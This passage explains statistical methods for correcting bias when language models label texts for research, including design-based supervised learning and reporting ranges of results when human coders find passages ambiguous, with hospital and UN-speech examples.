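The model's "yes" rate at the second hospital is 10.5 points too high, so the correction lowers it from 40.5% to 30%. The same correction lowers the first hospital's rate from 33.5% to 30%. To get the same margin of error from human labels alone, the researcher would need about 1,400 labels per hospital.

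Design-based supervised learning (DSL), from Egami and colleagues, uses the same idea for regressions and other analyses. In its simplest form, it replaces each label with

model label + (*S*/π) × (human label − model label)

where *S* is 1 if a human coded the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that text for human coding. Suppose π is 5%, and the model answers "yes" (1) where the human answers "no" (0). The corrected label is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. This strange number makes sense in the total, because for every error of this kind that the human finds, there should be about 19 more in texts nobody checked. Each of those still counts as 1, and the −19 cancels them.

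The researcher must know each text's probability of being selected for checking, π, and it can't be zero for any text. Someone who checks only the texts on which models disagree can't use this correction for the whole collection, since the other texts had no chance of selection.

Removing bias makes estimates less certain. Baumann and colleagues found that mixing human and model labels with no correction gave false positives 30% to 38% of the time. A method related to DSL reduced this to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave fewer wrong conclusions overall than any combination of human and model labels. In theory, a well-chosen λ should make the combined estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone, but λ is hard to choose well with few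 human labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that DSL made estimates less precise, but they recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open models.

These methods remove bias only relative to the human labels. If the human coder always misses irony, the correction will remove the model's correct "yes" labels as well as its false ones. If the codebook supports both readings, the correction will follow the human's reading and give a narrow margin of error that doesn't account for the other.

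*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) also describes a way to estimate the error rates of three or more models without human labels. Like the Dawid-Skene model, this method assumes that the models' errors are independent and that each text has one true label.

### Reporting a range instead

Nakamura and colleagues found that texts that divide people tend to divide models too. They propose reporting every result that the defensible labels allow. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passages. The patient clearly expresses distrust in 250 and clearly does not in 630, and the other 120 are ambiguous. The rate of distrust is 25% (250/1,000) if none of the ambiguous passages count as distrust and 37% (370/1,000) if all of them do, so the researcher would report that the rate lies between 25% and 37%.

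The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts, so coding more passages won't shrink it. Only a clearer codebook can.

Another approach is to pick one of the human labels for each text at random, repeat the analysis many times and combine the results. This makes sense if each text has one right label and the coders are unsure what it is. If both labels are defensible, the method weights each reading by how many of the coders happened to choose it. Nakamura and colleagues' range does not require weights.

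Researchers can judge ambiguity in a random sample of texts instead of reading them all. For the rest, they can use disagreement among several models as a rough measure of ambiguity, then use the sample to correct that measure, much as DSL corrects labels. The fuller version of the method also uses the sample to correct model errors on texts that have one right label.

Nakamura and colleagues applied this approach to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to see which countries present climate change as a security issue. They reviewed 200 passages and judged 24 to be ambiguous. One listed climate change alongside refugees, war and violence as challenges needing urgent action, which may or may not present it as a security issue. Both DSL and an uncorrected analysis gave much narrower ranges than the ambiguity-aware bounds, even though different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages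 could reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

The range can also be wider than any consistent reading would produce. If the rate of distrust is between 25% and 37% at each hospital, the gap between them could be anything from −12 to +12 points. But the gap reaches 12 points only if the researcher counts every ambiguous passage as distrust at one hospital and none at the other. If all the ambiguous passages are ironic remarks, applying a single rule for irony would give 25% at both hospitals or 37% at both, with no gap.

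The method also depends on people recognizing ambiguity. In the United Nations study, three researchers flagged doubtful passages, but the one who had written the codebook made the final decisions. Missing ambiguous texts is worse than flagging too many, because it makes the range too narrow. If 50 of the 630 passages coded as clearly free of distrust could also support "distrust", the upper limit should be 42%, not 37%. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label can't be ruled out. But a very cautious researcher might flag 400 of the 1,000 passages, making the range 40 points wide, too wide to answer most questions.
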